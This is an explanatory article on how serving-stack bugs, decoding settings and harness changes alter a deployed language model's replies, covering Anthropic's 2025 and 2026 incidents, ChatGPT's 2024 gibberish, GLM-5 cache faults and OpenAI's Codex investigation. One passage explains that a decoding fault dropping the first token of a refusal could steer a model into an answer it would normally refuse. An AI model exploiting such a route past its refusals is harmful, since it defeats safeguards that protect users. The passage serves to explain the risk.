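# How Serving Bugs and Decoding Settings Change the Behavior of a Deployed Language Model

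## How a served model turns a request into text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on its *weights*, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. After training, the weights stay the same unless the developer retrains the model or converts it to another number format. Users send requests to a service, which produces replies using a *serving stack* made up of the weights, number formats, compiled code, hardware, routing, decoding settings, prompts, filters and product software. A *configuration* is one complete choice of the other components for given weights. Operators often change the configuration, which can change the replies.

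### From the user's message to tokens

A request often goes first to a *harness*, the software that runs a model as an agent and manages its prompts, tools, memory and retries. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, describes a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. The harness combines the customer's message with a *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, the refund policy, the account history, and a list of tools, such as those for looking up an order or escalating the case to a human. The model receives all of this as a single input, called its context. If an operator rewords an instruction or a search returns a different policy document, the model gets a different input, even if the customer types the same words.

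The model reads this input as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A *chat template* converts the list of messages into one token sequence and inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message ends. *Chat templates*, in the documentation of Hugging Face's widely used model library, compares two models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. They expect different markers and perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. This mistake may not produce an error message, and Hugging Face's post announcing the feature, also titled *Chat Templates*, warns of "severe, silent performance degradation".

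vLLM is an open-source serving engine, a program that loads a model's weights onto chips and uses them to answer requests. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, a 2025 open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on that engine. On a benchmark of 4,000 requests, the vLLM installation produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with about 1,300 from Moonshot's own service. The main cause was that vLLM did not pass on the parameter for appending the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. Fixing the chat template and its settings raised the number of valid tool calls more than fourfold without retraining.

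### Router, batch and caches

A large service runs many servers, and a router picks one for each request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this setup for Claude models, which run on three types of chips: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Some servers are configured for ordinary inputs and others for very long ones. The routing is "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tend to go to the server that handled the first. A change in load balancing can therefore move a user to a differently configured server and keep the user there, as happened to some Claude traffic in August 2025. Anthropic holds its platforms to what it calls strict equivalence standards, but its stated aim is the same response quality on every platform, which does not require identical tokens.

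On the server, the request joins a *batch*, a group of requests that the server computes together. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, explains that requests in a batch share the large overhead of moving the model's weights through memory. Engines of this kind update the batch after every step, so finished requests leave and waiting ones enter while the refund reply is still being written. Other customers' text does not leak into the reply, but the size of the batch can still affect the arithmetic because most engines lack *batch invariance*, the property that a request's result does not depend on batch size.

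The server then works in two phases. In the prompt phase, it processes all input tokens in parallel and computes the probabilities for the first new token. In the generation phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each new token depends on two vectors, a key and a value, that the network computed for every earlier token at each attention layer. The *key-value cache* stores these vectors so that the server does not have to recompute them. For a model with 13 billion weights, Kwon and colleagues put the cache's size at 800 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a request of about 2,000 tokens. The chips have tens of gigabytes of memory, so operators have an ongoing reason to compress, move or share the cache.

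A *prompt cache* keeps such stored work from one request to the next, so that a long system prompt needs to be fully computed only once. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* states that the stored and new segments must match exactly and that caching has no effect on the generation of output tokens. In theory this is true, because the stored vectors are identical to the ones they replace, but whether the results match to the last bit depends on the code. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, points out that some attention routines process cached and new tokens separately, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

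Newer models make the bookkeeping harder. Most layers of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July 2026, keep a running state of fixed size and overwrite it at every token. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the engine has to copy that state at selected points, for example once every 32,000 tokens, before the next step overwrites it. When the engine moves caches between machines that use different block sizes, it also has to clear the unused regions, or stale data from earlier requests could leak through. An error in this code could corrupt the model's context even when its weights are intact.

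### The forward pass and number formats

A *forward pass* is one run of the input through the network's layers. The chip carries it out with *kernels*, low-level routines for operations such as matrix multiplication. Different chips need different kernels. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) presents one for TPUs, because vLLM's method of scattering the key-value cache over many small memory pages fits poorly with a TPU compiler designed for data of fixed shape. Kernels can also change with the load on a single GPU. For Kimi K3 in small batches, vLLM replaces the general matrix-multiplication routine with its own, which uses different circuits on the chip and cuts the delay by about 10 percent. The two routines compute the same product mathematically but may round it differently.

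How much the rounding matters depends on the number format. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its precision. Serving engines commonly use three formats:

| Format | Total bits | Bits for the fraction | Gap between 1 and the next larger number | Stored value of 1.00012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | about 0.0000001 | 1.00012004 |
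| FP16 | 16 | 10 | about 0.001 | 1.0 |
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | about 0.008 | 1.0 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but less precision. The stored values in the last column come from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how precision affects reproducibility. The study also shows why the order of addition matters, using the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 value, so the total rounds up to about 1.008. If 1.0 is added second, each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away, so the total is exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

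Operators can lower the precision further through *quantization*, which means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Kimi K3 ships with most of its weights in a 4-bit format. Third-party quantization of a model released in 16 bits is a borderline case because it changes the stored numbers without changing the training.

### From logits to the next token

At the end of the forward pass the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its *logit*. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities, and the *temperature* T controls how widely those probabilities spread:

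p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0. The first has probability 0.98 at T = 0.5, 0.88 at T = 1, and 0.79 at T = 1.5. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking, but raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the less likely token's probability from about 0.02 to 0.21.

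*Decoding* is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable one. It is also called temperature zero, but the formula cannot divide by zero, so software that accepts this value treats it as a special case. *Sampling* instead picks the token using a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. With the two tokens above, a draw of 0.9 selects the second token at T = 1, because it exceeds the first token's probability of 0.88, but selects the first token at T = 0.5. Changing the temperature can therefore change a reply even when the random seed is fixed.

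Two further rules shorten the list of candidates before the draw. *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Hydari and Iqbal's refund example gives four possible next steps these probabilities at T = 1: look up the order 0.637, escalate the case 0.202, ask for clarification 0.142, deny the request 0.019. (Real tokenizers would split such names into several tokens.) Top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two, with rescaled probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, since the first two add up to only 0.839. Both rules prevent the agent from denying the request at this step, which it would otherwise do in about one run in fifty.

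*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p for open-ended text because methods that search for the most probable text fell into repetitive loops, while unrestricted sampling drifted into incoherence. The paper attributes the incoherence to tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose combined probability is substantial. A fixed k also works poorly, because some contexts have hundreds of reasonable continuations and others have one or two. The experiments used GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the failures may not be as severe in current models. Top-p is still in use, and Anthropic reported typical values of 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude in 2025.

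The engine adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the cycle, so one different token early on changes the input to every later step. Many engines speed up the cycle with *speculative decoding*, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. In vLLM's measurements, this raised the speed for a single user of Kimi K3 from 118 to 370 tokens per second. The rules for accepting the proposed tokens are designed to keep the large model's probabilities unchanged, so the draft model should affect only speed if the implementation is correct.

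Some of the tokens a model generates are *reasoning tokens*, intermediate text that comes before the answer or between tool calls and is not part of the visible answer. In the multi-step conversation shown in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the service carries the input and output tokens over to the next step and discards the reasoning tokens. The *reasoning effort* setting controls how much of this text the model produces. OpenAI lists values from "none" to "max", but the supported values and the default differ by model, so a developer who switches models may get a different effort level without choosing it.

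### From tokens to the reply

Before the raw output becomes a reply, a parser separates it into reasoning, an answer and any tool calls. The harness may check a tool call against a schema, retry it, block it with an output filter, or switch to a fallback. The same output can lead to a refund or a transfer to a human agent, depending on the rules in place.

Such rules can also affect decoding. Moonshot's own service runs Kimi K2 with a component called the Enforcer, which permits only tokens that correspond to tools named in the request. The vLLM installation had no such component, and vLLM found that even after the repairs, the model sometimes called tools that were not in the current request. A tester who used only Moonshot's service would have been unlikely to see this.

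### Three kinds of change

Changes along this path have three origins. *Faults* are changes that nobody intended, such as the missing marker in the Kimi K2 prompts. *Numerical side effects* come from software that works as designed. For example, a busier server forms a larger batch, a kernel adds numbers in a different order, and two nearly tied tokens swap ranks. *Chosen settings* include the temperature, the reasoning effort, the system prompt and the decision to serve a 4-bit version.

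The reply alone may not show which of these caused a change. If the support agent escalates a case that it used to look up, the cause could be a broken template, a rounding difference between nearly tied tokens, or a higher temperature. The remedies differ. Engineers can roll back a fault, while numerical side effects persist as long as the operator runs kernels that lack batch invariance. A setting needs no repair, but someone has to record it and tell the people who rely on the model.

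A fault can also come from the way two components interact. vLLM deliberately drops undeclared template parameters as a security measure, and Kimi K2's template accepted the crucial parameter without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it. Because both components worked as their makers intended, someone inspecting them separately could easily have missed the fault.

Moonshot AI has since released a tool for checking whether other companies serve its open weights correctly. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives reference scores from the company's own service, including 98.4 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. These scores apply to a configuration with a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit on output length. A safety test also runs on only one or a few configurations, so it may be unclear whether its result holds for the weights, for the serving stack around them, or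 only for the settings used in the test.

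## Faults in routing, compilation and token selection

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough that the company investigated and found three separate bugs in its serving stack, which it explained in a postmortem on September 17.

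Such complaints are common, and many are never confirmed. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought this case notable because the users were right. He also recalled Anthropic's assurance that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Anthropic blamed the bugs alone and denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, though outsiders cannot check this directly.

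The bugs overlapped in time but affected different models. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, listed in the table, are cloud services that also offer Claude.

| Bug | Models | Platforms | Start (2025) | Fix (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own platform; far fewer requests on Bedrock and Vertex AI | August 5 | First deployed September 4; rollout complete by September 16 on Anthropic's platform and Vertex AI, and by September 18 on Bedrock |
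| High probability for tokens that did not belong | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Claude API, on TPUs | August 25 | Opus models affected until August 28, Sonnet 4 until the rollback of September 2 |
| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5; probably also some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Claude API, on TPUs | August 25 or 26 | Rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3; also rolled back for Sonnet 4, as a precaution |

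### Short requests on long-context servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once) of 1 million tokens. It had configured a separate group of servers for these long inputs. On August 5, the router began sending some ordinary requests to that group, about 0.8 percent of all requests to Sonnet 4.

The misrouted share stayed small for more than three weeks. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, the rules that spread traffic over servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context group. The misrouted share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. It was much lower on the cloud services, peaking at 0.18 percent on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

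About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected can be much higher than the share of requests misrouted, which began at 0.8 percent, because agents make many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, a user who made 50 requests would have a 33 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992^50). At 16 percent, ten requests would give an 83 percent chance.

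However, sticky routing tended to keep a conversation on the wrong server, so the requests were not independent. For a given share of misrouted requests, this affects fewer people but affects each of them more. One developer could get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague using the same model for similar work saw nothing unusual. Anthropic described the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, its engineers did not immediately suspect the load-balancing change.

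Anthropic has not explained why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, Tim Kellogg (2025), an outside commentator, presumed that these servers ran a version of the model trained differently to handle long inputs, but nobody has confirmed this. If so, the misrouted users received different weights under the name Sonnet 4, and a test of the ordinary weights would not have covered the model they were using. Otherwise, the same weights performed noticeably worse in a different serving configuration.

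### Thai characters in English replies

The second bug came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on August 25. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Others got Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors.

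Top-p sampling normally removes improbable tokens, but it could not help here because the fault raised their probabilities before the cut. For example, if a Thai token should have a probability of one in a million, a decoder with a top-p of 0.99 would almost always discard it. If a fault first raises that probability to 0.2, the decoder keeps the token and picks it about one time in five. The token then becomes part of the context for everything that follows, although Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake like this.

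Anthropic's first public notice about the Opus models was much vaguer than the postmortem. According to the notice, as Willison quoted it, a rollout of the inference stack (the software that runs the trained model) degraded the quality of Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28. Users might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code". The dates and models match the second bug, but the notice didn't mention foreign characters, so users who had seen them could not have been sure that it described the same problem.

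After the rollback on September 2, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These should catch a Thai word in an English reply, but are less likely to catch a wrong English word or variable name, which the same kind of corruption could also produce.

### How the most probable token disappeared

The third bug had the longest history, which began with the size of Claude models. A Claude model is too large for one chip, so Anthropic divides it among tens of chips or more, and the probabilities for the next token are spread across several of them. To apply top-p, the software has to rank the tokens by probability, which requires moving data between chips and sorting it.

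In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Decoding is greedy at that setting, so it should always pick that token. Engineers deployed a workaround for the zero-temperature case before they knew the root cause.

They later traced the problem to a mismatch between number formats. Claude's next-token probabilities are in BF16, but the part of the TPU that does elementwise calculations works natively in FP32. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into TPU instructions, can therefore keep some intermediate results in FP32 to save time. The compiler setting that permits this, `xla_allow_excess_precision`, is on by default.

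Extra precision is usually harmless, but it causes problems when two steps have to agree and only one of them has it. For example, two tokens might have probabilities of 0.4512 and 0.4508. The first is ahead in FP32, but BF16 values in this range are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.4512 and the tokens are tied. A step using BF16 may then choose the second token while a step using FP32 chooses the first. In Anthropic's software, such disagreements sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic concluded that the apparent compiler bug of December 2024 was the expected effect of the setting.

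In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the precision mismatch and improved the handling of tokens near the top-p threshold. The engineers believed they had removed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. The workaround had been masking a second fault, in an operation called approximate top-k, which now began to affect users.

Anthropic's postmortem dates this deployment to August 25 in one passage and August 26 in another. The second date is more likely, because the postmortem's timeline lists deployments on both days and the one on August 25 introduced the character bug. The company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), also lists August 26 as the start of the problem. It lists September 5 as the end, a day after the postmortem's date for the Haiku 3.5 rollback.

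### What approximate top-k should do

Exact top-k returns the k highest values in a list. *Approximate top-k* is faster but may miss a few of them. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Google engineers on searching large databases for similar items, explains why TPUs benefit from it. The fourth-generation TPU can perform 274 trillion operations per second in its matrix-multiplication unit, but only 4.3 trillion of other kinds, such as comparisons. Selecting the highest values consists mostly of comparisons, so exact top-k can take longer than the multiplication that produced the values.

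Their method has two stages. The software first divides the list into L bins and keeps only the largest value in each. It then sorts the L survivors and returns the top k. A high value gets lost only when it shares a bin with a higher one. If the top values fall into the bins at random, the expected *recall*, meaning the share of the true top k that the operation finds, is at least

((L − 1) / L)^(k − 1)

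The software can therefore choose the number of bins to meet a recall target. JAX, the Google programming library that includes the operation, documents a default target of 0.95. For k = 100, this takes about 1,930 bins, so each bin would hold about 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

The errors are also much less harmful than a 5 percent loss may suggest. The top token cannot disappear, since no other value in its bin is larger. With 1,930 bins, the second-ranked token disappears only if it lands in the same bin as the first, a chance of about 1 in 1,930. The token ranked 100th has a 5 percent chance of disappearing, because any of the 99 higher tokens could displace it. Anthropic therefore expected inaccuracies only among the least probable candidates and considered the approximation safe for sampling.

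The faulty version broke this guarantee. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the top token could be among the missing. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and compare what happens when each of the first two goes missing:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
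| Original probabilities | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Second token lost to an ordinary approximation error | 0.96 | – | 0.04 |
| First token lost to the bug | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last two rows show the probabilities after rescaling. The ordinary error barely changes the outcome. With the bug, the decoder can't pick the token it should nearly always pick, and it picks the second token 60 percent of the time instead of 6 percent. Lowering the temperature does not fix this, because at temperature zero the decoder would choose the second token every time the fault occurred.

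The same arithmetic applies when the missing token is the first word of a refusal. The decoder would have to choose another opening, which might lead into an answer the model would normally refuse to give. Anthropic described the effect of its bugs as lower quality and reported no case of this kind, so the risk is an inference from how the decoder works.

### Why the bug was hard to reproduce

Whether the operation failed depended on things that should not have mattered, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Failures also depended on batch size, which usually varies with traffic. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of server load, but that statement describes its policy, and the bug may still have unintentionally been more frequent at some traffic levels than at others.

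Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the fault and sent it to the XLA team, who had developed the algorithm. But the program returned correct results on a CPU. According to TensorFlow's *approx max k*, the documentation of the same operation in another Google library, only the TPU version is optimized. Other processors fall back on a plain sort, so a developer who tests the code on a laptop runs a different algorithm from the one that serves users.

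Anthropic confirmed the bug only for Haiku 3.5. After the first rollback, it noticed user reports about Opus 3 that were compatible with the bug. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but rolled the code back there too. Sonnet 4 was also subject to the other two bugs during the same weeks, so any of the three could have caused a bad Sonnet 4 answer at the end of August.

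### What Anthropic changed

As a lasting fix for the third bug, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k. The exact operation had once been too inefficient to use, but Anthropic found that this was no longer true and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The company also moved some other operations to FP32 so that they all run at the same precision, and continued to work with the XLA team on the compiler fault.

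This repair also changed the model's behavior slightly, because exact top-k can include or exclude different tokens near the top-p threshold. Developers who had tuned an application on the old servers were technically now using a new configuration, and Anthropic warned that in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting their top-p value.

Anthropic's usual evaluations had not detected the degradation, so it also developed more sensitive ones to distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can catch routing errors that don't occur on a test server that receives requests directly. Finally, it planned better tools for investigating user complaints without weakening the privacy rules that limit when engineers may read conversations.

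Some outside engineers thought the list was incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check that a single function returns the right result. The published test program for the compiler bug only printed its output for a person to read, and Hearn objected that Anthropic's main response was to rely more on evaluations. His point is strong for approximate top-k, because checking that the largest input value always appears in the output requires no language model and no judgment about quality. However, the test would have to run on real TPUs with many batch sizes, and it could still have passed because the fault was sensitive to neighboring operations.

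Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, asked in the same article whether using three hardware platforms is worth slower development and a worse customer experience. Two of the three bugs occurred only on TPUs, but the routing error had nothing to do with the type of chip and could have happened at a company with a single hardware supplier.

### The ChatGPT gibberish of February 2024

OpenAI had a more conspicuous failure a year and a half earlier, on February 20, 2024, when ChatGPT began giving some users fluent-looking nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) reprinted one reply that contained the phrase "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type" and switched to Spanish partway through.

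ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* reported that some people on Reddit suspected a change in temperature. They were wrong, but the guess was reasonable because a very high temperature also makes a model string together improbable words.

OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), traces the fault to an optimization that introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model picked slightly wrong numbers, and the resulting words made no sense together. More technically, "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". A small numerical error can have this effect because token numbers are only labels, and neighboring numbers may stand for unrelated words. The report is a few sentences long and does not specify whether the kernels miscalculated the probabilities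 or corrupted the choice made from them.

OpenAI marked the issue as identified seven minutes after it opened the incident, and said ChatGPT was working normally about seven and a half hours later. Anthropic's bugs lasted between a few days and several weeks. Part of the difference is probably that anyone could recognize the ChatGPT replies as broken, while most of the degraded Claude replies were still coherent and had to be compared with the model's usual output.

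Both companies had been trying to improve the service. OpenAI's fault and Anthropic's character bug each came with an optimization, and the approximate top-k fault surfaced because engineers had corrected an earlier error. None of these changes involved retraining the model.

Some failures in the same layer only stop the service. On June 17, 2024, most ChatGPT requests failed at one point during an outage of almost two and a half hours. OpenAI (2024) attributed the outage to a combination of causes: a problem in the inference engine prompted a rollback, the rollback caused failures in the system that passes events between services, and another bug gave users empty replies, which they were unlikely to mistake for the model's answers.

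### Later incidents

GLM-5 is a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. In spring 2026, developers who used it for coding agents reported garbled text, endless repetition and rare characters. Z.ai published an explanation of the cause on April 30, according to traeai's *Scaling Pain* (2026), an entry in a Chinese index of technical articles. The details below come from an English summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*.

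Z.ai's engineers could not reproduce the errors in their standard test environment. The errors appeared only when the engineers imitated the production system and increased the load. Two timing faults in the handling of the key-value cache caused the errors.

The first fault arose because Z.ai uses separate machines to process prompts and generate replies. The first group processes the prompt and writes the resulting vectors directly into the memory of the second, which generates the reply. When a request ended early, the second machine could free its memory and assign it to a new request while the first was still writing. The late data then overwrote part of the new request's cache, and the model continued from a context that no longer matched the user's prompt. In the repaired system, the second machine waits for confirmation that all writing has finished, or never started, before it reuses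 the memory.

The second fault occurred when the server moved stored cache data back into the GPU's memory. To save time, the server started computing during the transfer, without ensuring that the data had arrived before the computation needed it. Z.ai added a synchronization point so that the computation waits for the data. Another digest of the company's post, on traeai, lists the same two causes.

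Z.ai also found a warning signal in speculative decoding. When the large model's cache is corrupt, its predictions stop matching those of the draft model, and it accepts very few of the proposed tokens. When the large model is stuck in a loop, the next token is easy to predict, and it accepts nearly all of them. Z.ai's servers now stop a reply if the average accepted length falls below 1.4 tokens once the reply is longer than 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 96 percent. The engine already computes this signal for every request, so monitoring it takes little extra work. It may miss a fault that makes an answer worse without making the text unusual.

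The GLM-5 errors depended more directly on load than any that Anthropic described. Heavy traffic made the timing conflicts more likely, so the service could get worse at busy times even though Z.ai had not switched to a cheaper model. A user may therefore notice a real decline at peak hours but misidentify its cause.

Other companies' notices tend to give less detail. According to a copy of an Anthropic status notice kept by the monitoring service Pingoru (2026), some requests for structured output had reduced quality for almost ten hours on April 22 and 23, 2026. Structured output restricts which tokens the decoder may choose, so that the reply follows a format the developer specifies. The problem affected only some kinds of format rules and did not affect requests without structured output. This places the fault in or near the component that enforces the format, but Anthropic did not publish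 the cause.

Anthropic's *Opus 4.8 degraded service* (2026), a status entry for June 6, gives no cause. It records only that engineers identified an issue, deployed a fix and closed the incident, all within 47 minutes. "Degraded service" could mean slow replies, failed requests or worse answers. Many other entries also omit the cause, so the incidents with published causes are probably a small and unrepresentative part of the total.

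A deployed model's behavior can also change when the inference layer is working correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) traced a month of complaints to three changes in its products, none of which had affected the API.

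## Changes in the software around the model

Developers can send requests to Claude directly through Anthropic's API or use a product that adds its own instructions, settings and history to each request. The three changes in the April 2026 report affected only such products: Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Anthropic checked its API and inference layer early on and found nothing wrong. People using these products therefore got worse results from the same weights and inference code.

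### A lower default effort

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Code ran it at high reasoning effort. Some users complained that the model used up their token allowance and occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model did slightly worse on most tasks at medium effort but responded much faster. On March 4, the company made medium the default.

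Technically this was a tiny change. Claude Code sends an effort value with every request, and the new version sent a different one. Anthropic told Max and Team subscribers about the new default in a release note, which survives in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, and called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". A dialog in the program gave the reasons, and users could switch back with one command.

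Most users didn't change the default effort level, even after Anthropic added a startup notice and a more visible selector, so the default determined how much thinking the model did for them. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported in mid-April that people on the Pro plan could not change the effort level in Cowork or in Claude's desktop app. Anthropic restored high effort in Claude Code on April 7 and called the March decision to lower it the wrong tradeoff.

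### Reasoning deleted on every turn

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model has access to its reasons for previous edits. A prompt cache usually saves the service from recomputing this history for each message. After a period of inactivity, the service clears the cached work to make room for other users, and the next message requires a full recomputation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives an extreme case from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. In a 900,000-token conversation, the first message after an idle hour can use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

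On March 26, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping everything. By mistake, it went on deleting for the rest of the session, sending the API an instruction with each request to keep only the most recent block of reasoning.

Suppose a session contains ten blocks of reasoning when the user leaves for lunch. After the user returns and the model adds two more, it should be able to read blocks 10, 11 and 12. With the bug, it could read only block 12.

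The loss could also affect unfinished work. An agent often makes many tool calls in response to one message and reasons between them. If the user sent a follow-up during this process, the message started a new turn, and Claude Code dropped even the reasoning behind the current task. The model still had access to the files it had edited, but to less and less of its reasoning for the edits. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

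The bug also used up allowances faster, although the change that introduced it was meant to do the opposite. Each deletion broke the exact match that the prompt cache requires, so the service had to recompute the text after it. Anthropic believes this explains a separate group of complaints about usage limits.

Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the company's own use of the product all failed to catch the bug. A tester could see it only by leaving a session idle for over an hour and then continuing for several turns. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix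 on April 10.

Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case. Willison, a heavy user, had eleven of them open when he read the report, and estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. He is probably not typical, but a test suite that used only new sessions would not cover most of his work.

The code was also hard to review because the bug arose where three components interact: Claude Code's handling of context, the API, and the model's reasoning feature. A reviewer who read only the Claude Code side would have seen a valid API request. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code with the other relevant repositories included, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

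### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. When Anthropic released the model on April 16, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

While investigating the complaints, engineers ran *ablations*, removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each removal. They used a broader set of evaluations than before, and one showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

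A limit on length can affect the quality of the work because the text between tool calls goes back into the model's context. An agent that writes down what it learns can use that note ten steps later. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. The 3 percent figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from the one evaluation that Anthropic singled out, has no margin of error, and Anthropic blamed the line in combination with other changes to the prompt. The average loss across all users could have been smaller, and the loss on long tasks could have been larger.

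Users had little chance to connect the decline with its cause. Anthropic's *Changelog* entries for April 16 list a new effort level and many small changes, but not the length limit. One commenter in InfoQ's article called it deceptive to publish benchmark scores and then change the system prompt without telling anyone. InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic withdrew the limit. The phrases he quoted differ from the deleted line, so he may have found older instructions that Anthropic never promised to remove.

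The first two changes overlapped from March 26 to April 7, and each affected a different group of users. Together they looked like a vague, general decline, and Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce it at first. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code. It has also promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

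### OpenAI's Codex investigation

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints half a year earlier, with less clear results. Users of Codex, its coding agent, reported worse performance around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025. OpenAI's metrics showed no obvious problem, but a group of engineers spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large issue that would explain a consistent decline. The team thought the cause was a combination of smaller faults and changes in how people used the product.

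Older hardware was one of the smaller faults. The engineers built statistical models that related hourly user retention to details of each request, such as the software version, the time of day and the type of chip. They also evaluated each type of hardware. The older machines performed slightly worse, and the retention data gave this result some support, so OpenAI removed them from service.

Codex handles conversations that outgrow the context window through *compaction*. When the window is nearly full, the harness prompts the model to summarize the conversation, clears the context, and starts again with the summary as the first message. OpenAI also found in its evaluations that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, which makes sense because each summary leaves something out. If a user says at the start "do not touch the payment code" and the first summary omits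 this, no later summary can restore it. Codex sometimes added to the loss by summarizing earlier summaries.

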